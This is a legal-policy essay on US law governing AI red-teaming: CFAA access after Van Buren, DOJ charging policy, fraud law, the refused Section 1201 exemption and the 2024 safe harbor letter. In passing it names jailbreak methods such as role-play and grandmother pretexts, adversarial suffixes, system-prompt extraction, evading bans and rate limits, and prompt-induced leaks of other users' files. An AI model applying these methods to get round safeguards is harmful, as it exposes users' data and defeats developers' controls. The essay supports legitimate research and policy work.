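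| Model stealing | Copies a model by studying its answers | Possible | No | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task it was not built for | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data the model learns from | Possible | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a model before someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploit | Attacks ordinary bugs in the surrounding code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

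They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading. Most of the worries in the third column are therefore out of date, unless a court uses Barrett's footnote to revive some of them. The two attacks on the underlying software still count as hacking under any reading. The damage column also still applies, because Van Buren was about access.

The paper rated evasion safe even on the broad reading because the terms it assumed banned reverse engineering and disruption but did not mention tricking the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms now forbid bypassing safeguards, so without Van Buren a jailbreak would look riskier today than evasion did in 2020.

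Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that reprogramming a model impaired the system's integrity and so counted as damage. Their example was an image classifier that researchers had tricked into counting squares. A jailbreak also gets a model to do something its developer did not intend, so on their view a successful one might be a damage offence. That seems wrong, or at least inconsistent with their view of evasion, where they find no damage because the attacker has only tricked the system into a wrong answer. Counting squares did not change the classifier, just as a jailbreak does not change a chatbot for its next user.

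Poisoning is different because its effects can last. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours, after users exploited the way it learned from conversations to make it post racist messages. A red-teamer who planted thousands of false ratings in a live chatbot's feedback system, to see whether the next version would learn from them, would risk a real claim of damage. Running that experiment on a downloaded model would be much safer.

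### Is a jailbreak a break-in?

The argument that a jailbreak is not hacking starts with the login. The tester has a valid account, so she has already passed the only gate that checks who she is. After that, she types text and gets text back. The model uses the same weights for harmful and harmless answers, and she has not opened any folder that was closed to her. The refusal she got around is a trained behavior that may fail if she repeats the request, so it does not work like a lock. In another footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court linked gates to authentication, meaning a check on whether a user's credentials let them proceed.

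Someone arguing the other side would point out that many safeguards are separate pieces of software. A filter that screens prompts before they reach the model is code the company installed to keep people from certain information. The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors notes that a barrier need not be impenetrable, since in real hacking cases the technology often "permits" the illegal access. The argument is stronger if a company loosens its safeguards for approved customers. Answers about attacking computer networks, for example, would then be open to some accounts and closed to others, which starts to resemble Folder X.

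The first argument is stronger for an ordinary jailbreak. The manual says that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant entered an area in order to obtain or alter information "stored there", and an answer about poisons was not stored anywhere until the model wrote it. The hidden instructions that developers give a chatbot are a harder case, because they already exist as text that the company meant to keep from users. But the chatbot repeats them from its own conversation, and the tester has not entered another part of the system. A jailbreak must also be judged separately under copyright law's rules on bypassing technical locks.

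The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said the results took tens of thousands of attempts, using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use and sometimes contained pieces of the articles. The Times's lawyer replied that the newspaper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

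OpenAI made no claim under the CFAA in its motion. It used the hacking accusation to suggest that normal users would never see such output. In spring 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan let the main copyright claims go ahead and dismissed some others, without deciding whether the Times had hacked anything. At that stage he had to assume that the newspaper's factual allegations were true. The episode therefore sets no legal precedent for treating jailbreaks as hacking, but it shows how a developer may describe an outsider's test when the results hurt it in court.

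### Three testers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all test the same hosted chatbot.

Ana sends several hundred prompts asking for forbidden content from an account in her own name, and some of them work. She has broken the usage policy, and the company can close her account. After Van Buren, she probably has not violated the CFAA, because she used her own access and reached nothing that was closed to her. If she ran so many requests at once that the service failed for other people, the company could allege damage, but it would have to prove that she meant to cause it.

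Ben did the same as Ana until the company banned him, and he then signed up again with another email address. His best argument is that the company disabled one account but still lets anybody register. The ban notice and the Power Ventures case weigh against him. His position is worse if the notice clearly barred him personally from the service, or if he had to get around a block on his phone number or payment card, much as Power Ventures changed its IP address. An automated email about a suspended account is a weaker signal than a lawyer's letter, but Ben would still be unwise to rely on the difference.

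Carla is testing a chatbot that can search files and email for its users. She writes a prompt that gets it to return another customer's document. She has now reached information behind a gate that was never open to her. Older attacks on databases also work by fooling a company's software into handing over records, and few lawyers would call them harmless for that reason. It may not help Carla, then, to say that she only typed a sentence and the company's own software fetched the file. The manual for federal prosecutors lists accessing someone else's account as an example of a case they may bring.

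The offence requires intentional access, so Carla is in a better position if the leak surprised her. She loses that advantage if she repeats the prompt to see what else comes out. She could avoid most of the problem by testing only on her own accounts, as the Parameter Labs team did, and trying to read data in one account from another.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Prosecutors could once have charged even someone like Ana, and the Justice Department was reluctant to rule it out. In the Sandvig case, the head of its computer crime section testified that it was not "impossible" for the department to prosecute someone for research like Wilson and Mislove's, although he did not expect it to. Judge Bates was unwilling to make researchers rely on that expectation.

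In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). To qualify, testing must aim solely to find or fix a security flaw, be designed to avoid harm, and serve mainly to improve security or safety. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

The U.S. Department of Justice also limits prosecutions regardless of the person's motive. Prosecutors may not base a charge of exceeding authorized access on a breach of the terms of a web service that is open to the public, including one with paid registration. They also may not argue that a user's permission ended automatically when she broke a rule. The department's manual gives fictional accounts on hiring websites as one example. But if the owner later expressly revokes permission, for instance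 through a clear cease-and-desist letter that the person has received and understood, the department will treat any further access as unauthorized.

The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It is not a defence in court, according to legal experts cited by Krebs on Security, and the manual expressly states that it creates no enforceable right. A future administration could rewrite it without asking Congress.

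The definition also covers only security. In April 2024 the bug bounty company HackerOne asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI red-teaming for other harms, such as bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) argues that the existing wording leaves a potential gap for people who do this work. HackerOne sells AI red-teaming, so it stood to benefit, but the wording supports its point. For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women has found a flaw that people would not ordinarily call a security vulnerability.

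The department seemed sympathetic. That autumn a senior official, Nicole Argentieri, called independent AI red-teaming essential to the integrity and safety of AI systems. She said the department was revising its framework for vulnerability disclosure programs to cover reports about AI, according to a HackerOne press release (2024). That framework advises organisations on how to invite such testing, and revising it does not change whom prosecutors may charge. In October 2025, HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the charging policy still did not explicitly cover AI testing for non-security harms, and repeated the request to the White House science office. By January 2026 the company was offering a standard promise for firms to adopt, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026).

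The gap is narrower than HackerOne's letters suggest. Ana does not need the research exception because the limits on terms-of-service cases already protect her, whatever her purpose. Carla may qualify for it, since a chatbot that leaks other people's files has a security flaw. The gap matters most to someone who does more than break terms of service while studying something other than security. If Ben returned after a clear ban to finish a study of racial bias, the policy would not tell prosecutors to decline to prosecute him.

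### When a study depends on a lie

A tester can stay within the CFAA and still have a problem with fraud law. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe learning this while planning a study of online age checks. Participants would wear simple disguises and present various identity cards to see what got through. The team worked with a legal clinic to design the study around the CFAA, then realised that the deception was the bigger legal difficulty.

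The broadest federal offence is wire fraud. A prosecutor must prove a deception that mattered to the victim, an intent to defraud, the use of electronic communication across state lines, and a scheme that would have deprived the victim of money or property if it had succeeded. Online activity easily meets the communication requirement, but most red-teaming does not meet the others. A tester who tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, or that her late grandmother used to read her napalm recipes at bedtime, is lying to a machine, and the answer she gets is one the company sells to any subscriber.

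However, a researcher who lied only to a machine could still be charged with fraud. Federal prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud and CFAA violations after he downloaded academic articles in bulk from the JSTOR database. They treated his changes of network address as deception. Swartz died in 2013 before a trial could test the theory. The Xiao paper also notes that the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, so a researcher who made no money could still be accused of fraud. Someone who impersonated an employee to obtain a chatbot's hidden instructions or details of its training would be closer to fraud than someone who asked it for a bomb recipe.

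False details at registration are riskier when the company would have refused the real person. Ben pays the full price under another name, but the company would not have sold to him if it had known who he was. Xiao and colleagues reported in March 2025 that courts disagreed about whether this kind of deception was fraud. Two months later, the Supreme Court held in Kousisis v. United States that lying to bring about a deal can be fraud even if the liar did not intend the victim to lose money overall. The defendants in that case were contractors who had obtained payment, whereas Ben obtained only the use of a chatbot, and a prosecutor would still have to show that this was property. A person who invented a university post to get free credits from a researcher access program would have a much weaker defense.

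The CFAA also makes it a crime to use unauthorized access to further a fraud and obtain something of value. This offence does not apply if the only thing obtained was the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. Forged documents raise separate problems under identity fraud laws. For example, if a chatbot service checked ages with identity cards, a researcher could not safely test the check with a convincing fake.

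Courts have sometimes protected deception in the public interest. In Desnick v. ABC, a case about undercover television reporters, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim partly because the reporters' only scheme was to expose bad practices. In a 2018 ruling earlier in the Sandvig case, Judge Bates found that the researchers had a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" to websites. Neither decision gives researchers a general right to lie, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the First Amendment does not protect speech used to commit fraud.

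Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price, use no more deception than the study needs, and avoid taking anything of value, including confidential information. Approval from a university ethics board does not settle the legal question, though they say many academics assume it does. Written consent from the company would remove most of the risk, but the company may then try to steer the research. They also warn that a graduate student on a visa could lose the visa after a fraud conviction.

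## Copyright law on bypassing technical locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 because digital technology had made near-perfect copying easy. The law also covers locks on computer programs, and breaking one can be a violation even if no copyright infringement follows. Red-teamers worried that getting around an AI company's safeguards might count as breaking a lock. A petitioner asked for an exemption in 2023, and the government refused it in October 2024, partly because officials thought the law did not cover what the testers were doing.

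### What counts as a lock

Section 1201 forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if users normally have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to get to the work. A password on a subscription database fits this definition, but a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison does not. A company suing a jailbreaker under this section would have to identify a copyrighted work, a lock that controls access to it, and what the jailbreaker did to get past the lock.

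The work could be part of the software around the model. A hosted chatbot includes several programs, which may display the chat window, add instructions to the user's prompt, filter inputs and outputs, and track each customer's usage. Copyright probably protects at least some of these programs, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which explains the refusal. It is unsettled whether copyright protects the model itself, partly because copyright covers what people create and a training process sets the model's weights. Even if the model is protected, a customer may never get access to it, since other programs can relay messages between them.

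### How the government grants exemptions

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, including ones for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. For other exemptions, it set up a review every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, collects petitions and evidence and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. A new exemption lasts three years.

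The first review, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, most of them renewals. One renewal covers good-faith security research, but supporters of the AI petition doubted that it would protect someone testing a chatbot for bias. The Justice Department's policy on charging hackers has a similar gap.

People who want a new exemption must show that it would cover at least some copyrighted works and that their intended use of those works is probably lawful under copyright law. They must also show that Section 1201 is the cause of the difficulty they describe, and that the difficulty already exists or is likely to arise within the next three years.

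The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning each point must be more likely true than not. The Register gives petitioners no benefit of the doubt on whether a use is lawful. Evidence of harm must be "real, tangible, and concrete", and does not include isolated cases or mere inconvenience.

The Librarian's exemptions cannot release anyone from a contract or from other laws, such as the CFAA. They also cannot allow people to distribute tools for breaking locks, which separate parts of Section 1201 forbid. If those parts applied to jailbreaks, a researcher could have an exemption for running an automated jailbreaking program and still face a claim for sharing it.

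### The 2023–2024 petition

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition, asking for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He suggested that the exemption include measures against misuse. The U.S. Copyright Office listed his proposal as Class 4 of seven.

Three organisations supported Weiss in the first round of comments but asked for a broader exemption: HackerOne, the policy company OpenPolicy, and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security research. They wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. OpenPolicy and the Council also wanted it to apply to AI that does not generate content. A group of academics, several of whom co-wrote the safe harbor paper, joined them in the reply round, which closed in March 2024, the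 same month as the open letter on safe harbors. The academics preferred the term "trustworthiness research" to the Council's "alignment research" because it was broader and more common, and the Council adopted it.

Three sets of opponents filed comments. ACT, a trade association for app developers, called the proposal a threat to "all software markets". The two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would let people break into disc players, since manufacturers were building AI into them. Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, said that supporters had not identified any lock that the research required breaking. It also argued that lawmakers had only begun to consider how to govern AI, and that researchers should not use this process to create new law indirectly.

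At the online hearing on 17 April 2024, Geiger, speaking for the Hacking Policy Council, called opponents' talk of testers guessing passwords by brute force a "hyperbolic diversion". Elazari of OpenPolicy said AI testing needed methods beyond those of traditional security work. Longpre, speaking as an MIT doctoral student, said the line between generative and other AI was a little artificial. Weiss did not take part.

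Englund, for Joint Creators II, complained that the exemption would reach "any computer under the sun". He argued much more convincingly that the Copyright Office had no power over contracts, so it could not help researchers if they were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a company's terms of service.

Hardly anyone disputed the value of the research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office to stress its value. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. Even if researchers copied protected material, she wrote, every fair use factor would favour them.

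Before judging the petition, she narrowed it to generative AI systems that run on a company's servers, because the evidence of difficulty concerned only those. Researchers who attacked downloadable models had reported no obstacles. She also found a flaw in the supporters' wording, which protected testers who worked on a lawfully acquired device or with the authorization of the system's owner or operator. For attacks on ChatGPT, this wording would have covered only testers with OpenAI's authorization, who would not need an exemption.

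### The evidence of harm

Supporters cited *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreak prompts on popular chatbots. *MasterKey* tested two OpenAI models, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard, and reported no trouble doing so. It left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of the main study, partly because Ernie was optimised for Chinese and partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension. Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that account controls and usage limits held back research. But *MasterKey* had not said that the researchers would have bypassed Baidu's controls if the law had allowed it.

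Perlmutter gave little weight to Reid Southen's suspensions from Midjourney, for a similar reason. After the company banned him, Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project, and Midjourney did not threaten him with a Section 1201 claim for doing so. Perlmutter also noted that the safe harbor paper did not support its estimate of what such bans cost or compare that estimate with a typical research budget.

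Supporters relied on the same paper as evidence of the broader chilling effect. Longpre and colleagues had pointed out that security researchers once needed an exemption, that OpenAI had accused the New York Times of hacking, and that someone had petitioned for an AI exemption. Perlmutter rejected all three as evidence because the security researchers did different work, OpenAI had not clearly tied its accusation to Section 1201, and a petition is not evidence for its own claims. Nobody had named a study that a researcher dropped because of this law.

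The record contained little evidence, but the standard is also hard to meet for research that never happened, because people who abandon a study rarely write down which law deterred them. Perlmutter did not require lawsuits or threatening letters. She wrote that the lack of concrete examples mattered because she doubted that a company could win a Section 1201 claim over this kind of research, and that a vague fear of such a claim was not enough without a realistic threat.

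### Why the Register recommended refusal

Perlmutter gave two reasons. The first was that the harm came from the companies' control of their own platforms. Even without Section 1201, a company that does not want outsiders testing its model could close their accounts, refuse to sell them more usage, change the model without telling anyone, or withhold information about which model is running.

Statements by the exemption's supporters strengthened Perlmutter's case on this point. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". The safe harbor paper had warned that a legal safe harbor would not prevent suspensions, and argued that researchers therefore needed a technical safe harbor as well. Perlmutter quoted this warning as evidence that an exemption from Section 1201 would not solve the problem.

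Her second reason was that the testers did not appear to be breaking any locks. She went through their techniques one by one.

**New accounts after a ban.** The academics said that a suspended researcher might sign up again with a different credit card and phone number, or use a colleague's account. Perlmutter called a login system a "paradigmatic" access control and said that breaking into one through a back door could violate Section 1201. But most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use it, since the login still works as designed. Perlmutter added that she was not approving of the practice. The risk under the CFAA also remains.

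**Rate limits.** Many AI services block users who send too many requests too quickly. The Council said that researchers could get around these limits by rotating their IP addresses or using "backoff" software, which waits longer after each error before trying again. Perlmutter answered that such a limit does not require users to provide any information in exchange for access, only to slow down. Backoff software obeys the limit, and OpenAI's documentation includes sample code for it. She had little evidence on IP rotation, but she cited a 2016 Indiana case in which the court rejected a Section 1201 claim about blocked IP addresses because people could still reach the website from other addresses.

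**Prompts.** Jailbreaks defeat separate filters, hidden instructions that the company adds to a prompt, and further training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. Perlmutter concluded that none of these safeguards effectively controls access to a work. A user doesn't need a key to get past them, because an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts will work. The safeguards are also unreliable. In one study, OpenAI's filters failed to stop 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them.

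She also doubted that jailbreaking would be circumvention even if the safeguards were locks. Her example was a chatbot that refuses a question about malware but answers it when it is asked as part of a role-play. As far as the evidence showed, the system processes the role-play like any other prompt, and the role-play does not disable the safeguard. The method closest to a traditional break-in adds a string of seemingly random text to a request, but she thought this too might do no more to the model's training than a well-worded prompt would.

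Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means continuing to train it on their own data. Researchers had found that this could weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident and with harmless data. Perlmutter thought that safety training a customer could undo by mistake was unlikely to be an effective lock.

### Where the NTIA disagreed

The NTIA sent its views to the Register on 24 September 2024. It supported an exemption for trustworthiness research and wanted to drop the requirement that the tester own the device or have the operator's authorization. However, it agreed with Perlmutter on most of the techniques. It thought that opening a new account after a ban was not circumvention, and that getting around a rate limit was not either, because a user who reaches the limit already has access to the software.

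The NTIA and Perlmutter disagreed about hidden instructions. The NTIA believed that a tester circumvents a technical measure if she uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot reveal the instructions that its developer trained it to keep secret. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking, as the evidence described it, was unlikely to fall within Section 1201.

The NTIA has a better argument about extracting hidden instructions than about an ordinary jailbreak. The text exists before anyone asks for it, which also makes hidden instructions a harder case under the CFAA, and normal questions do not usually reveal it. However, the company gives no customer a key to that text, and a model trained not to repeat its instructions can fail in the same way as a model trained not to discuss poisons. Of the techniques in the record, this one gives researchers the most reason to worry about Section 1201.

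The NTIA responded to the point about contracts by observing that breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty than violating Section 1201. An exemption would help researchers who might risk losing an account but would be deterred by the prospect of a copyright lawsuit. The NTIA accepted academics' statements that Section 1201 had deterred them separately from the fear of suspension. Perlmutter considered those statements too vague because none of them identified a study.

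As a fallback, the NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read the existing security research exemption as covering at least some AI research, on the theory that a biased output might itself be a security flaw. She declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and the AI research was of a different kind from the security research it covers. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, so it would not have helped people who attack hosted chatbots without permission.

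She also had practical doubts. Earlier exemptions let people break locks on things they owned or had lawful access to, but this one would have applied mainly to other companies' servers, where answering many prompts costs money. She said she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the effect on free or cheap services.

### Was the refusal a partial win?

The Librarian followed the recommendation, and the U.S. Copyright Office published the final rule, which took effect on 28 October 2024. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

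The Hacking Policy Council did not get the exemption it wanted, but the reasons for the refusal favour its members. If a company accused a researcher of violating Section 1201 by typing clever prompts, her lawyer could cite a detailed government analysis concluding that she probably had not. The NTIA wanted the exemption and disagreed with part of that analysis, but it agreed about accounts and rate limits, which makes the rest of the analysis more convincing. Granting the exemption might even have done some harm. Perlmutter warned that it could imply that similar work outside its terms was illegal, when it probably was not. For example, a tester who did not meet the definition of good faith might have appeared to be breaking the law.

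Still, this is weaker protection than an exemption. Perlmutter qualified nearly every conclusion with phrases such as "based on the record here", and she considered only hosted generative AI. Her reasoning would not protect a tester who broke into a login system or decrypted a home appliance's software to study the AI inside it. It also gives limited reassurance to someone who extracts hidden instructions, because the NTIA has set out the argument against it.

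A court would not have to follow the analysis either. A granted exemption is a regulation that lifts the ban for certain people, but a refusal leaves the law unchanged, and the Register's reading of the statute is an official opinion. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in Loper Bright v. Raimondo that judges must decide for themselves what a federal statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive. A judge would probably take the Copyright Office's view of copyright law seriously, especially since its reading of the password cases matches what most trial courts have decided. But those courts do not bind each other, and there was no case law on prompts for the Office to follow.

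Even with an exemption, OpenAI or Anthropic could have banned a researcher's account for a test the exemption allowed, because account bans rest on the contract. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to try again at the next review if they could show that Section 1201 was hurting their work.

### The 2027 cycle

For the next review, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) invited petitions in June 2026, with a deadline of 24 August. The Office announced its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes but names only Class 8, on repair, so it doesn't show whether any of the other nine concerns AI research.

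The existing exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met meaningful opposition. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Supporters of new exemptions must file their legal arguments and evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Online hearings will follow, then the consultation with the NTIA, the Register's recommendation and the Librarian's final rule. The U.S. Copyright Office will not accept new issues or evidence in the reply round or later. If AI research is among the ten classes, its supporters cannot wait until the reply round to file, as the academics did last time.

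They would also need better evidence. The most useful would be a researcher's account of a particular study that she dropped because of Section 1201 and would otherwise have run despite the risk of a ban. A study of hidden instructions would be the best candidate, because the NTIA already believes the law applies to it. If nobody petitioned by the August deadline, the next chance will be the review for exemptions that start in October 2030.

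## The 2024 open letter and its two proposed protections

In March 2024, while the Copyright Office was still collecting comments on the AI petition, some of the academics who supported it also appealed directly to AI developers. Researchers at MIT, Princeton and Stanford drafted an open letter asking the companies to protect outsiders who test their models in good faith. The safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues, published at the same time, gives the details of the proposed protections.

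Lucas Mearian reported in Computerworld that the letter had more than 150 signatures and went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney. By June it had more than 350 signatures, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The signers included the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, who also co-wrote the paper, the journalist Julia Angwin and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, according to Digital Watch's *AI researchers call for access to generative AI systems*.

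The 2024 signatories asked for "simple policy changes", according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. This was much less than another open letter had sought a year earlier, when it called on AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

DailyAI's article *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. The first was a legal safe harbor for good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness, covering researchers who followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second was "more equitable access", with independent reviewers handling researchers' applications to evaluate a model. The signatories hoped independent review would protect rule-abiding researchers from suspension and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.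 The paper develops the second request into the technical safe harbor, adding appeals and a promise to reinstate accounts.

ETCentric suggested that much of the interest came from a desire to see how companies train their models. Neither protection would have allowed that, because a researcher with both would still see the same product as any other customer unless the company separately gave her deeper access.

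### Two earlier safe harbors

The legal half of the proposal comes from software security, where many companies promise not to sue people who follow published rules when looking for security holes in their products. Longpre and colleagues drew on existing promises, including a standard one that HackerOne published in 2023. Amit Elazari, who had studied whether bug bounties protect hackers, and Harley Geiger gave the team feedback. A month later, both argued for the copyright exemption at the hearing.

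In early 2024, some AI developers already had security safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. A tester who found a way into another user's account could therefore have better protection than one who used her own account to get the chatbot to write hate speech. The letter's signatories wanted companies to close that gap.

Longpre told VentureBeat that the idea of a safe harbor for studying platforms came from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. In 2018 the institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and create research accounts for public-interest projects. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

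In the autumn of 2020, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who had built Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that let volunteers share the advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers kept the plug-in running, and Facebook suspended their accounts. That also cut them off from Facebook's official tools for studying advertisements.

In January 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a law in the white paper *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. Its draft bill would have blocked civil claims and criminal liability for certain research on social media. A project would qualify only if its purpose was to inform the public about a matter of public concern, it took reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, and it did not materially burden the platform's operation. Three senators put the draft almost word for word into their own bill.

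Two features of that draft matter for AI. It protected projects regardless of who ran them, because much useful research comes from people without formal credentials and because "journalist" and "researcher" are hard to define. It also left courts to decide whether a project met the conditions. Platforms could still have put up technical barriers, and the bill would not have required Facebook to restore the New York researchers' accounts.

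Longpre and colleagues kept the idea of judging researchers by their conduct, but asked companies for voluntary promises instead of asking Congress for a law. Companies can make promises much faster than Congress can pass a bill, but they can also refuse. The team also added protection for accounts, which someone studying a hosted chatbot needs more than someone reading public posts.

### What the company would promise not to do in court

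The paper contains model wording for companies to adopt. Under the legal commitment, the company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone doing good-faith research who complies with its vulnerability disclosure policy. The word "threaten" matters because a researcher without a legal budget may stop work after one stern letter, even if the company would lose in court. Four narrower promises follow.

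The company promises not to bring a Section 1201 claim over bypassing the technical measures that protect its eligible services. Since the Copyright Office's October 2024 analysis, this promise is most useful to someone extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions, a practice on which officials disagreed. The promise doesn't mention the separate ban on distributing tools for bypassing such measures, so a researcher who released her jailbreaking program would have to rely on the general promise not to sue.

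The company also agrees to treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. A company that had authorized the testing in writing would struggle to call it hacking later. The promise might even help in a criminal case, since a prosecutor would have to explain why access the owner had approved was unauthorized.

The legal promise covers "your security research", while the promise about terms covers "your model research". Longpre and colleagues clearly meant to protect tests of any behaviour that a usage policy forbids, but a company's lawyer could still argue that a study of racial bias isn't security research and so isn't protected. A company adopting the text could fix this by changing "security" to "model".

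Under the third promise, the company waives any part of its terms of service and usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for the purpose of that research. A researcher could jailbreak a chatbot for her study without breaching the contract. If she then used the same account to build a competing product, the ordinary terms would apply. Using the chatbot's harmful answers to train a safety filter is a harder case, because the filter might count as part of the research or as a new product.

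Finally, the company says it will "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action against her. For example, a film studio might sue an artist for publishing copies of its characters made with an image generator. The generator's developer could not stop the case, but it could confirm that the artist had followed its rules.

None of the four promises requires a company to spend money on a researcher, including on her legal defence. The letter's signatories nonetheless wrote that a legal safe harbor would "indemnify" research, which usually means covering someone's losses, and the March version of the paper uses the same word. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues changed it to "protecting", which is more accurate, in the abstract of *Position* (2024), the version for a machine learning conference that July.

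### Who decides what counts as good faith

These promises apply only to good-faith research, so it matters a lot who decides whether research qualifies. In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's policies reserved for the companies "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

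To illustrate their concern, suppose a researcher follows every rule and publishes a paper that embarrasses the developer. If the developer alone judges good faith, it can decide after reading the paper that she lacked it, and she loses the protection when she needs it. A careful researcher would know this beforehand, so the promise would do little to reassure her.

Without the discretion clause, a judge would compare what the researcher did with the company's published rules. The company could still present its logs as evidence. But researchers would get a firm answer only after someone sued them. The Knight First Amendment Institute accepted the same problem in its bill, which would leave researchers to judge for themselves whether a project qualified and to prove it in court if a platform sued. Still, a company has less reason to threaten someone if it knows a judge might disagree.

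The model wording does not specify who decides. A court would probably decide the question itself, since the text does not reserve it for anyone else, but a sentence ruling out sole discretion would have been safer.

### Keeping the account open

The technical safe harbor is meant for cases like that of Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned but did not sue, so the legal safe harbor would not have helped him. He told VentureBeat that the first of his three bans came within eight hours of his investigating and posting his results, and that the bans had cost him nearly $300.

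Here the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. That is weaker than the flat promise not to sue, probably for a good reason. Lawyers decide whether to sue, but software often flags accounts, and no company could promise that it would never flag a researcher by mistake. The other commitments mostly deal with what happens when something goes wrong.

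The company must not restrict a study because the results might go "against the interests of our company". Facebook's response to reporting with its CrowdTangle tool shows why someone might want this in writing. After reporters used the tool to produce unflattering stories, Facebook broke up the team behind it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The promise would be hard to enforce by itself, since a company trying to get rid of a critic could cite a breach of the usage policy instead. A researcher would need to see the reasons for the company's decision and have someone else check them.

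The company must also offer a research access program with "independent, transparent, and timely review" of proposals. Longpre and colleagues had found that applicants to existing programs sometimes got no answer. Many had the impression that knowing people at OpenAI improved their chances, although the researchers acknowledged that companies might have too many applications and too few staff to read them.

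If a company restricts an account for alleged misuse, it must provide a transparent appeal and reinstate the account if the restriction penalized good-faith research. The wording does not require a refund or compensation for lost time, so a researcher who won her appeal after a conference deadline would get back only her account.

### Approval in advance or review after a suspension

To keep these promises, a company has to distinguish researchers from people who misuse models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this is the hard part and propose two ways to do it without leaving the decision to the company.

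In the first design, a trusted university, government body or non-profit would receive API keys and decide which of its researchers could use them. The company could trace each request to an organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse under its keys. Meta had already given outsiders access to its social media data through a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan.

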